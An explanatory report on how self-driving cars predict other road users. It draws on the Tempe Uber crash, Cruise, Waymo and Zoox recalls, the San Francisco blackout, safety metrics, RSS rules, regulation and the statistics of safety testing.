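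Suppose a vehicle is 48 metres from the line at 12 m/s, so it will arrive in four seconds:

- If the green light will last at least six more seconds, the vehicle can cross on green.
- If it will end within one second, the vehicle will be at least 36 metres away when the light turns amber, and the driver will probably stop.
- If it could end at any time between one and eight seconds from now, the predictor still has to allow for both outcomes.

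Signals that adapt to traffic often produce the third case. *HONEST-CAV* (2026) describes junctions where a learned controller sets each cycle only when the previous one ends. The paper's software estimates upcoming signal changes by combining the controller's likely choice with past timings. A broadcast from such a junction would contain a forecast, which could be wrong.

Radio delay is a smaller problem when only the light's colour is sent. If a light changes every 30 seconds, information that is 0.3 seconds old is out of date only 1% of the time. Delay matters more if the roadside equipment also sends predicted paths, as Yin and colleagues propose. In their single-vehicle test, a 400-millisecond delay raised the final error only from 1.49 to 1.52 metres, but it raised the average error over the whole path from 0.76 to 1.36 metres. They consider forecasts with delays of up to 400 milliseconds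 reliable, although a planner also needs accurate positions for the first second or two.

The technology is not new, since Oh and Peng's Ann Arbor recordings date from 2015 to 2017. But a broadcast helps only at junctions equipped to send one, and recent research still uses a limited number of sites. Yin and colleagues' main dataset covers 28 junctions, and the 2025 study that estimated signal timing from vehicle positions treats V2X as a future addition.

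A power cut that turns off a traffic signal's lights can also stop its radio broadcast, unless the radio has backup power. If the broadcast stops, the car must treat the signal as unknown rather than rely on the last message. The car may also lose contact with its operator if the power cut disables mobile networks.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Many stopped at junctions with their hazard lights flashing, and tow-truck operators spent hours removing them. Mayor Daniel Lurie said the city had heard that Waymo cars were blocking emergency vehicles, and he called the company's chief executive to ask that they be removed. Waymo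 suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars recognise dark signals and treat them as four-way stops, and that they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from a person before it proceeds. So many cars did this at once that a backlog formed, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks when its fleet was smaller, and says they had worked in smaller outages.

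The main failure Waymo describes is therefore insufficient fallback capacity. None of the published accounts identifies a wrong forecast of another road user's motion. Forecasting could still have contributed, because uncertainty about who would go next at a dark junction might have prompted some of the requests. Waymo has not explained what triggered them, or said how many cars stalled and for how long.

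Other causes are possible. Axios reported that the outage affected mobile networks and that experts suspected the cars had lost contact with Waymo's staff. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, raised the same possibility in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, but called it speculation. He also suggested that the cars might have rejected the advice they received, or that a poor system for sorting requests might have lengthened the delays. Photographs showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so staff may have needed to free the cars in a particular order.

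#### How a backlog forms

Suppose 300 cars are in the area affected by the power cut and each reaches a dark signal every two minutes, making 150 crossings a minute in total. If one crossing in ten leads to a request, staff receive 15 requests a minute. If each request takes 30 seconds to answer, one person can handle two a minute, so eight people can keep up.

With only five people answering requests, the backlog at first grows by five cars a minute. After ten minutes, about 50 cars are waiting and a new request takes five minutes to reach the front of the queue. Waiting cars make no new requests, which slows the growth, but they also block lanes and delay other traffic.

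These figures are invented, but they show why a modest software change could matter a lot. If only one crossing in 20 led to a request, there would be 7.5 requests a minute and the same five people could answer them all. Waymo's main response was a software change of this kind. It began updating its cars with information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also said it would improve its emergency procedures and its training for first responders.

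#### When many cars lose the same evidence

A company can have enough staff to help cars with unrelated problems but far too few when many cars have the same problem at once. If each of 1,000 cars needs help 0.1% of the time, and their problems are unrelated, an average of one car needs help at any moment, and there are almost never more than five. A power cut affects hundreds of cars at once, so the average from normal days is a poor guide to how many staff the company needs. Even 7,000 successful crossings do not rule out a serious backlog.

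A single car cannot tell from one dark signal whether the fault is local or covers a third of the city, but a connected fleet can combine its cars' reports. Once the first few cars had reported dark signals, the fleet had evidence of a wider outage. Waymo's update is meant to give every car that context, though it helps only if the car receives it before losing its connection.

Many cars can get stuck together without a power cut. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo vehicles became stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Some ran out of power and needed towing. Lurie then asked California to set standards for self-driving cars during major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). Later that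 month, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) described proposed federal standards to stop robotaxis from blocking emergency crews.

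## Which crashes came from evidence the car had but misused?

Some self-driving cars have hit people and vehicles that their sensors had already detected. In these crashes, the other road user was at least partly in view and the software forecast the wrong path, unlike in Santa Monica, where the girl was out of sight until she ran into the road. The best-documented case is the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, because the NTSB investigated it independently and published a record of the software's forecasts. For most later crashes, the main source is a recall report. The manufacturer writes this report and submits it to NHTSA, so it is better evidence of what the company admits than of why the crash happened.

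### Tempe, March 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 was driving itself north along Mill Avenue at about 44 mph (20 m/s), using experimental software from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, where there was no crosswalk. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone.

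The software first classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then forecast a path from the usual goal of that class and the object's tracking history. It would expect a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, to continue along that lane. Three of its rules mattered in Tempe:

- When an object's class changed, the software ignored all its earlier positions.
- It treated objects in the "other" class as stationary.
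- It did not give pedestrians the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It could still forecast such a crossing from their speed, but only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the sequence:

| Time before impact | Classification | Forecast | Car's response |
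|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | vehicle | none | none |
| 5.2 s | other | stationary | none |
| 4.2 s | vehicle | stationary | none |
| 3.9 s | vehicle | moving along the lane to the car's left | none |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between stationary and moving along the left lane | none |
| 2.6 s | bicycle | stationary | none |
| 2.5 s | bicycle | moving along the left lane | none |
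| 1.5 s | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane | planned to steer around her on the right |
| 1.2 s | bicycle | in the car's lane | detected an emergency, but held back braking for 1 s |
| 0.2 s | bicycle | in the car's lane | sounded an alarm and planned to slow gradually |

The car hit her at 39 mph. She was walking from left to right, so the plan to pass on the right would have steered the car towards where she was heading.

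#### Constant velocity would have been enough

The NTSB places the pedestrian about 3 metres from the central reservation when the radar first detected her, and about 6 metres from it, at the edge of the left through lane, 1.7 seconds later. She was therefore walking at roughly 1.7 m/s. At that speed, she would have been about 13 metres from the reservation when the car arrived another 3.9 seconds later. The car's lane ran from about 10 to 14 metres. These positions are approximate, but any speed from 1.1 to 2.1 m/s would have put her in that lane.

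The car was 74 metres away at that point. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and allowed it to build up only gradually, but even then the car needed only about 42 metres to stop. It could have started braking as late as about 2.2 seconds before impact and still stopped in time. Her successive positions were enough for the software to make this forecast without classifying her as a pedestrian or a cyclist.

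#### The last 1.2 seconds

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then suppressed braking for one second to check the hazard and give the operator time to act, but it did not alert her. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash after that second, the software did not apply that braking to lessen the impact.

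Braking immediately would have helped, but how much depends on the limits. The car was about 22 metres away when it detected the emergency. These are rough estimates of the impact speed if it had started to brake then:

| Braking from 1.2 s before impact | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| What the car did | 39 mph |
| 7 m/s², with Uber's limit on build-up at the time | 35 mph |
| 7 m/s², with the faster build-up Uber later allowed | 23 mph |
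| Full braking on that road, after a 0.2 s lag | 14 mph |

Slowing down would also have given her more time to get out of the way. Volvo's standard emergency braking might have slowed the car, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement. With its braking system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These were Volvo's own simulations, and they assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, recreated the crash on a test track with a dummy, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

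#### What caused the crash?

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than the forecast, as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. But it found that Uber had not adequately managed the risk posed by the software's inability to classify the pedestrian and predict her path. Uber had reason to expect people to cross away from crosswalks, because its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and it trained operators to watch for such crossings.

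After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changed and to consider that pedestrians might cross anywhere. It also ended the one-second suppression, let the car brake even when braking could only reduce the impact, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. Uber reported that in its own simulation of the crash, a later version of the software recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and braked in time. This is weak evidence of how the software would handle other pedestrians, because Uber had changed it after studying this crash.

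More sensors would probably have made little difference. The radar detected her from about 107 metres, the lidar did so 0.4 seconds later, and the system reported no sensor faults. A sensor that identified people more reliably might have stopped the software from changing its classification of her, but the software already had the position data it needed.

### San Francisco, June 2022

On 3 June 2022, a driverless Cruise car was heading east on Geary Boulevard in San Francisco. It began a left turn into Spruce Street on a green light, according to Cruise's report to California's vehicle regulator, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Report of a Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2022). The turn was unprotected, meaning that no signal held back the oncoming traffic the car had to cross. A Toyota Prius was approaching from the opposite direction in a lane for buses and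 right turns.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022) describes what happened next:

1. The Prius approached at about 40 mph in a lane with a 25 mph limit.
2. The software forecast that it would turn right, into the path of the Cruise car.
3. A safety feature called the reflexive planner braked hard to avoid a front-end collision.
4. The Prius left the turning lane, drove straight on and hit the Cruise car near its right rear wheel.

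Stopping was safe only if the Prius turned. If it went straight on, the stopped car would be in its way.

The lane suggested that the Prius would turn, but its speed may have made a turn unlikely. A car rounding a street corner with a 10-metre radius at 5.5 m/s (12 mph) accelerates sideways at 3 m/s², which is already brisk. A car braking at 4 m/s² needs about 36 metres to slow from 40 mph to that speed. If the Prius was closer to the corner than that and still doing 40 mph, an ordinary right turn was unlikely. Cruise has not said how far away the Prius was when the software made its forecast, so it is unclear whether the speed should already have ruled out a turn.

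#### Was there a safer choice?

The recall report shows that the car braked because its software predicted a right turn, but it lists the cause of the defect as "not reported". Cruise argues that the car had to choose between "two different risk scenarios" and chose the one less likely to cause a serious collision. Cruise gives no distances or probabilities with which others could check this.

Cruise's description of the remedy weakens that argument. The company disabled unprotected left turns across its fleet, reduced the area where its cars drove, and then installed new software on all 80 affected vehicles by 6 July. It says the new version would have chosen a different path and avoided the crash. If so, the car had a safe path and was not limited to two risky options.

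Cruise and NHTSA also differed in emphasis. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), Cruise says that NHTSA suggested the recall notice and that the company agreed "in deference to the agency's position". Euronews (2022) reported Cruise's defence of the car's decision, but also quoted NHTSA as saying that an improper response by the driving system "can increase the risk of a crash". NHTSA had also opened a special crash investigation, which Insurance Journal (2022) explains is separate from the investigations that determine whether a vehicle needs a recall. Cruise points out that the police considered the other driver most at fault. That is relevant to blame, but a self-driving car still has to allow for drivers who speed or ignore lane markings.

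The Prius was in view, and the software had its speed and lane, so a radio message repeating its position and speed would have added little. The planner needed a forecast that gave appropriate weight to both a turn and a straight path, and a response that would be safe in either case.

### San Francisco, March 2023

The second Cruise crash looks at first like a case of missing evidence, because part of the other vehicle was hidden. On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car hit the back of an articulated city bus, a bus with two sections connected by a flexible joint. It happened on Haight Street, according to a California filing reported by Claims Journal (2023). Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) and the company's blog give this account:

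| What the bus did | What the car could detect | What the software forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Pulled out from a bus stop | both sections | the rear section would follow the front |
| Moved into the car's lane | rear section only | the hidden front was still moving, so the rear would keep moving |
| Slowed to a stop | rear section only | the bus was still moving forward |

The car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph. Nobody was hurt. Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* says the car reacted to the predicted motion of the bus's front section, which it could no longer see, instead of the actual motion of the rear section.

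The visible rear section provided enough evidence to correct the forecast. If the bus was braking at 1.5 m/s², its rear would have been 3 metres behind a constant-velocity forecast after two seconds. The joint between the sections cannot stretch that far, so the front must have slowed too. Even without this inference, the planner could have avoided the collision by responding to the rear section, which was directly ahead.

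Cruise's software relied on an earlier observation after newer evidence had contradicted it, whereas Uber's software in Tempe discarded earlier positions that would have revealed the pedestrian's path. The earlier method for tracking hidden vehicles showed that keeping a record of hidden objects is useful, but software must also update that record when new evidence contradicts it.

Cruise traced the fault to a software version released on 12 January 2023 and updated all 300 affected vehicles on 25 March, two days after the crash. It has not described how the new version predicts the motion of articulated vehicles. Cruise again left the cause field blank in the recall report, but elsewhere in the report it attributes the collision to a prediction error. This admission is credible because it is specific and against the company's interest, but it is not an independent finding.

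The claim that such crashes were extremely rare is harder to assess. Cruise says it had no other collisions of this kind in over 1 million driverless miles, and that simulations of similar situations rarely produced one. But the faulty software had been in use for only ten weeks before the crash, so an unknown share of those miles were driven before the fault existed.

The car could have avoided the collision using its own sensors, which could detect the rear section of the bus slowing. A message from the bus that it was braking, or a camera with a view of its front section, might also have prevented the collision.

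### Later recalls

Waymo had a similar problem with a towed vehicle in Phoenix, Arizona, on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so it stuck out into the next lane. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the software incorrectly predicted the pickup's motion. One Waymo car hit the pickup, the tow truck drove on, and a second Waymo car hit the same pickup several minutes later. Both collisions were at low relative speed and caused no injuries. Nine days later, Waymo began updating the software on 444 vehicles. The second collision illustrates how cars running the same software can repeat one another's mistakes until someone changes the software or warns the fleet.

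More recent recalls have had several causes. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (May 2025) described a fault that could cause a robotaxi to lose track of a person lying beside it and drive off. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) followed an incident in which a robotaxi drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that Waymo's cars had driven past ramp-closure signs.

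The recent recall most clearly attributed to prediction involves another Zoox robotaxi, which hit a car in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025. The robotaxi was empty and nobody was hurt. The other car was edging out of a driveway at right angles to the road. According to a Zoox statement quoted by Autonomous Vehicle International, the robotaxi predicted that the car would keep going, so it slowed down and steered right. The car instead stopped in the shoulder lane, and the robotaxi braked hard but could not avoid it.

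Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) fills in the cause field that Cruise and Waymo left empty, stating that at speeds above 40 mph the software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that a vehicle edging out would continue into the robotaxi's lane. The forecast was reasonable, because a car edging out of a driveway often does pull out, but drivers also edge forward to get a better view and then stop. Steering right lets the robotaxi pass behind a car that pulls out, but it is dangerous if that car stays where it is. If the forecast had treated both outcomes as likely, slowing down earlier and staying in lane would have been the safer choice.

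Zoox does not explain why the fault occurred only above 40 mph. One possible reason is that a faster car needs more distance to stop, which leaves it less time to correct a mistake.

Zoox paused all its driverless cars after the crash. Two days later, it let them return to areas where speeds stayed below 40 mph, and by 17 April it had updated all 270 affected vehicles. NHTSA (2025) also describes the defect as an inaccurate prediction, but its notice summarises Zoox's report, not a separate investigation. Zoox has not published the probability its software assigned to the other car stopping, or explained how the update changed it.

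The other car was visible as it edged forward, but no sensor could have shown for certain whether its driver would stop. All the robotaxi could have done was plan for both possibilities.

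## What must a developer show before calling such a car safe?

A developer has to show how often the whole car would harm someone, including when it lacks some information about its surroundings. Most published tests of predictors instead measure displacement error, the distance between predicted and actual positions. A 1-metre error that places a pedestrian on the pavement instead of in the road can be more dangerous than a 10-metre error that doesn't affect the plan, such as one about a car driving away down a side street.

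### What average error leaves out

A low average error can hide a few very large ones, and scores based on the best of several predicted paths ignore how probable each path is. *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) averages the error over all 20 paths its model generates, because nobody can know beforehand which is best. This is more realistic, but it can penalise a model for giving a useful warning. In the example of the 1,000 cars, if one of the 20 predicted paths for each car is a braking path, the average error rises from 0.62 to 2.1 metres, even though that path would give a planner some warning of the danger.

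In *Measuring What Matters*, Da, Isele and colleagues (2025) used 9,059 recorded scenarios to test whether predictors with smaller errors lead to better driving. They judged the driving by collisions, comfort and travel time, and found that it was only weakly related to average displacement error (ADE). Their own measure also rewards varied predictions in complex scenes, with variety measured by the area over which the predicted positions spread.

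That area can be small even when the predictions differ in ways that matter for braking. Suppose a predictor offers three equally likely end points at 0, 15 and 30 metres along the lane, each with an uncertainty of half a metre. Da and colleagues' formula gives an area of about 6 square metres. If one end point is instead 30 metres straight ahead and the other two are 15 metres ahead and 15 metres to either side, the area is about 87 square metres. A predictor could therefore increase the area more by adding two unlikely turns than by adding a stop.

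### Choosing test scenes by risk and by visibility

Most recorded driving looks harmless, partly because drivers act before anything goes wrong. In *SafeShift*, Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2023) looked for the danger those drivers avoided. For each road user in a Waymo scene, they calculated what would have happened if that person had continued along the lane at the same speed, as a distracted driver might. A scene in which a driver brakes early for a pedestrian therefore counts as risky, even though the two never came close. The researchers kept the riskiest scenes out of training and used them for testing. They also report that a change to the training reduced the collision rate of predicted paths by 10% on average.

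Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, applied a similar method to about 45,000 Waymo scenes, scoring risk from the self-driving car's point of view and reserving the riskiest 15% for testing. They compared four well-known networks with a "naive" one that received only the vehicle's own past motion. On average, the final error was 11% higher in the risky scenes than in scenes like those used for training, but the collision rate was 26% higher. These are the results for the risky scenes:

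| Model | Final error, best of six paths | Scenes in which a predicted path hit someone |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.4 m | 6.6% |
| AutoBot | 3.3 m | 3.2% |
| MTR | 3.5 m | 7.0% |
| SceneTransformer | 4.1 m | 7.8% |
| Naive | 11.3 m | 5.3% |

Wayformer had the smallest error but a higher collision rate than the naive model, whose forecasts ended 11 metres off. The researchers counted a collision when a predicted path came within 25 centimetres of another road user's recorded path, so these were not real crashes, and a planner might never have used the prediction. They also trained each model only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

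Neither study sorted scenes by what the car could see. A developer could do this by recording, for each forecast, how much of the nearby road was hidden, whether the signal state was known and how long each road user had been in view. The test set should include hidden places from which nobody emerged, because otherwise a car that stopped at every parked van would get a perfect score.

### Removing a cue and restoring it

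Sorting scenes shows where a predictor fails but not why. Hagenus and colleagues distinguish tests on selected scenes from tests that alter the inputs, for example by deleting a road user's earlier positions to see whether the model does more than extrapolate. The best test of a missing cue compares the model's predictions for the same scene with and without that cue.

Navarro and colleagues deleted irrelevant road users from the most crowded scenes and compared the results with those from intact, less crowded scenes. The final error was 21% higher, but both the deletion and the difference in scenes could have contributed. Scoring the same scenes before and after deleting such road users, as Roelofs and colleagues did in the study described earlier, isolates the effect of the deletion.

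*CoSel* (2026) comes closer to a paired test of missing evidence. Its driving system can use the car's own sensors, detections from roadside sensors, and plans shared by other vehicles. The test covered 5,962 moments in two simulated towns. At each moment, the researchers tried 15 constant-speed paths for the car and compared each path's predicted risk with whether the car hit anyone.

| Evidence available | Average error in predicted risk | Paths rated "zero risk" that hit someone |
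|---|---|---|
| Car's own detections | 7.4 percentage points | 7.1% |
| Plus roadside sensors | 7.3 percentage points | 2.9% |
| Plus other vehicles' plans | 7.9 percentage points | 2.4% |

Adding evidence removed about two thirds of the most dangerous mistakes, but the average error in predicted risk hardly changed. A developer who looked only at that average would have concluded that the extra sensors made almost no difference. The comparison isn't exact, because the set of paths rated "zero risk" changes with the evidence.

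### Checking the probability of rare paths

A predictor is calibrated if events to which it gives a 2% chance happen about 2% of the time. The planner needs calibrated predictions to weigh a possible collision against a needless slowdown. The *CoSel* predictor was too pessimistic in the middle of its range. Using its own and roadside detections, it predicted a 65% risk when the actual rate was 46%. Overestimating risk mainly causes delays. A collision on a path rated "zero risk" is worse, because the planner has no reason to slow down.

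Calibration is hard to check for rare events. If a calibrated predictor gives a 2% chance of braking in each of 1,000 forecasts, braking will usually follow between 11 and 29 of them. At a 0.1% chance, it will follow only one on average, which is too few to tell 0.1% from 0.3%. *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026) points out a related problem in training. Each recorded scene has only one outcome, so the network never receives the alternatives that could have followed.

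A predictor also has to include a path among its forecasts before it can assign that path a probability. *Mode Collapse Happens* (2025) reports that predictors sometimes omitted the correct order in which two road users would pass, even just before that order became inevitable.

### Testing the whole car

A closed-loop test includes the planner's response, the delay and the brakes, which forecast scores leave out, so the developer can measure collisions and impact speeds. For hidden hazards, the simulator should run each scene with someone behind the parked vehicle to measure harm, then with no one there to measure how much caution slows the car.

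However, simulated traffic can hide dangerous driving. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn that a planner may accelerate when it should give way and still avoid a collision, because the simulated drivers always yield. They therefore asked people to compare each planned path with a human driver's and judge whether the planned path added a danger. Software then classified the dangers, and people reviewed uncertain cases.

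Across 151 difficult scenes, the planner with the lowest average error (2.44 metres) added a danger in 65%, while the one with the highest (2.62 metres) did so in 51%. These figures describe the planners' own paths, not forecasts of other traffic. Sun and colleagues excluded scenes where the future was obviously uncertain, so that the judges could agree. This makes the labels more reliable but leaves out many of the scenes in which a hidden hazard matters most.

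### Harm without a fault

Uber's sensors reported no faults before the Tempe crash, and the software followed its rules. ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, covers malfunctions such as a failed computer. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns harm that can occur even when every component works as designed.

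The standard attributes such harm to an insufficiency combined with a triggering condition. An insufficiency is a gap in the specification or a limit on performance. A triggering condition is something in the scene that turns the insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. In Tempe, Uber had not specified that pedestrians might aim to cross outside a crosswalk, and the triggering condition was a pedestrian doing so. Developers have to reduce the risk from known dangerous scenarios, search for unknown ones, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

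Suppose the delivery van from the opening example and the self-driving car behind it are both travelling at 10 m/s, 10 metres apart, when a hidden cyclist rides out and the van brakes at 8 m/s². The car can brake just as hard, but only after the 1.17-second delay calculated earlier.

| Link in the chain | Evidence the developer needs |
|---|---|
| The van blocks the view of the side road | how often this happens where the car operates, and how much road it hides |
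| The car does not detect the cyclist | whether the software marks the area as unseen instead of empty |
| The predictor forecasts that the van will continue | how often vans stop in such places, and the probability the predictor gives to a stop |
| The planner keeps a 10-metre gap | which sudden stops the planner allows for |
| The van brakes, and the car responds 1.17 s later | the full range of delays, including the slowest, and whether the brake lights reach the predictor |
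| The car hits the van at 5.2 m/s (19 km/h) | braking tests on wet and dry roads, and the likely injuries |

No part has failed, and the developer could prevent this collision at several points in the sequence of events. A gap of 12 metres would be enough, even if the forecast remained wrong.

The developer also needs to measure each link under the conditions that the earlier links create. If the car follows too closely on one approach in ten and responds too slowly on one in ten, multiplying the two rates gives one approach in 100 where both happen. But if both happen mainly in heavy traffic, they could occur together on nearly one approach in ten.

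### What must the car assume about others?

Whether a 10-metre gap is safe depends on how hard the van might brake. Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, turns such assumptions into rules. It covers following distance, cutting in, right of way, places with limited visibility, and avoiding a crash that someone else has caused. The minimum following distance is:

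d = v_r·ρ + ½a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the rear car may accelerate at rate a during that time and then brakes at rate b or harder, while the front car brakes no harder than B.

A developer can use the same formula to justify very different following distances by changing the assumed braking rates. With both cars at 15 m/s, a response time of 1 second, a = 2 m/s², b = 6 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the minimum distance is 26 metres. If the rear car commits only to gentler braking, at 4 m/s², it needs 38 metres. If instead the rule assumes that the front car will never brake harder than 6 m/s², 21 metres is enough.

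The 2022 standard IEEE 2846 lists what a safety model must assume about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users, such as their maximum speed, acceleration and braking. It also covers people and vehicles that may emerge from hidden places. But it does not set the values, so developers choose them unless a regulator does. For a hidden pedestrian, these values can determine whether the car may pass at all, as in the earlier calculation for a parked lorry.

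The main advantage of such rules is that the planner does not need to know the probability of an emergency. It keeps enough distance in case the van brakes hard, even if the predictor assigns that zero probability. Engineers can also check a plan against a formula more easily than they can check a neural network, and regulators can debate a stated number.

Like reachable sets, such rules depend on accurate sensing and on assumed limits that may be too lenient or too strict. RSS is also mainly about whether the car would be to blame. A pedestrian who moves faster than the assumed maximum is hurt just as badly in a collision, so a developer should still estimate how often people do so and what happens then.

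### What the law requires

As of late 2026, the law leaves most of these choices to manufacturers.

UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a car to avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h, but only if nothing blocks the view. The car's duty to avoid hitting a vehicle that cuts in depends partly on whether that vehicle's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The regulation covers roads where pedestrians are banned, so the exception for blocked views matters less than it would in a city. UNECE scheduled a broader regulation on automated driving for a vote in June 2026. The draft relies on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring on the road.

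The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426, on approving fully automated vehicles, addresses hidden people more directly. It requires the car to anticipate critical situations, such as those involving pedestrians or cyclists hidden from view, and reduce the risk. It does not specify how fast a car may pass a parked van or how fast to assume a hidden child might run.

In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the safety of careful and competent human drivers as its benchmark. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. The Highway Code gives some idea of what careful driving involves. Drivers should be able to stop well within the distance they can see to be clear, and should pass parked vehicles slowly where pedestrians may emerge.

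American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal standard specifies how an automated car must drive past an area hidden from its sensors. A 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking includes a test in which a child dummy comes out from behind parked vehicles at 5 km/h. That is an adult's walking pace, so passing the test is weak evidence that a car would avoid a running child. Otherwise, NHTSA mostly acts after incidents, as when it asked whether Waymo's car had been cautious enough in Santa Monica.

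### How much driving is enough?

If a failure has probability p in each exposure, the chance of none in n independent exposures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on p:

p ≈ 3/n

A car that completes 3,000 tests without a failure could still fail as often as once in 1,000 tests. A single failure in n tests raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n.

The EU regulation gives one death per 10 million hours as an indicative limit for introducing automated vehicles. To show from driving alone that its cars meet this limit, a developer would need 30 million hours without a death, or about 560 million miles at an average of 30 km/h. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to NHTSA. At that rate, they would need more than five years.

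Rare hazards take longer to test, because only driving that includes the hazard counts. Suppose a developer wants to show that its car hits fewer than one in 10,000 children who run out from behind parked vehicles. The car needs to encounter 30,000 such children without a collision. If it encounters one every 100,000 miles, that requires 3 billion miles, or 29 years at two million miles a week. Developers therefore need simulations and test tracks, but 30,000 simulations without a collision only show that the failure rate is low in the simulator. The developer must also show that the simulated children, sensors and brakes behave like real ones.

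The 3/n rule also assumes that the exposures are independent. If m tests share the same scene and their outcomes have a correlation r, a common approximation for the effective number of tests is:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)·r)

Suppose the 30,000 simulations consist of 300 scenes with 100 small variations each, and r is 0.1. They then count as only about 2,750 independent tests, so the bound is one in 900 instead of one in 10,000. If all the variations of a scene always had the same outcome, it would be one in 100. Events on the road can be correlated too. The 7,000 dark signals that Waymo's cars crossed during the San Francisco blackout all came from a single power cut. Miles driven with the old software may also be weak evidence about an updated version.

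### Can the car notice that evidence is missing?

No test programme can cover every situation, so a car should also detect gaps in its evidence while driving. Some are easy to find. The software can calculate which parts of the road its sensors cannot reach, mark a signal as unknown, and detect when radio messages have stopped. It must then pass this information to the planner, which would otherwise receive the same empty list of objects whether the road was clear or hidden.

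Other monitors look for scenes that differ from the training data. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) proposes detecting them from gradients, the signals normally used to adjust a network during training. Choosing when to raise an alarm is difficult. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) found that prediction errors switch between a low-risk and a high-risk pattern. The high-risk pattern made up between 5.9% and 42.3% of cases, depending on the predictor and dataset, so a threshold that suits one combination may cause constant alarms in another. A monitor that gives a false alarm once in 1,000 checks would give 36 an hour if it checked ten times a second.

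A monitor of this kind can at most identify places where a child could be hidden. It cannot detect a hidden child, because it has no more evidence than the predictor.

The car also needs to respond safely to the alarm. Slowing down is often enough. If the car stops and asks for help, its safety depends on the answer it receives, as one of Waymo's encounters with a school bus shows.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

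American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for such a bus and then drove on too early. Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a software version released in August that changed how the car predicted other road users' intentions. Waymo's cars already had a feature for keeping out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, so the car moved off.

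The software therefore misused evidence it already had. The defect came from a change to prediction that affected another part of the software, and a test of forecast accuracy alone could easily have missed it.

Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October and updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The company says the fix passed validation, but the recall report gives no details of the tests. The report lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

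Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted an average of 1.5 violations a week, including five after Waymo told it on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those five may have involved cars that had not yet received the update. The district asked Waymo to stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off times. On 24 November, an NHTSA official cited 19 incidents and asked Waymo whether it would do so and whether it had put an appropriate fix in place (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo said its fixes were sufficient and declined to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

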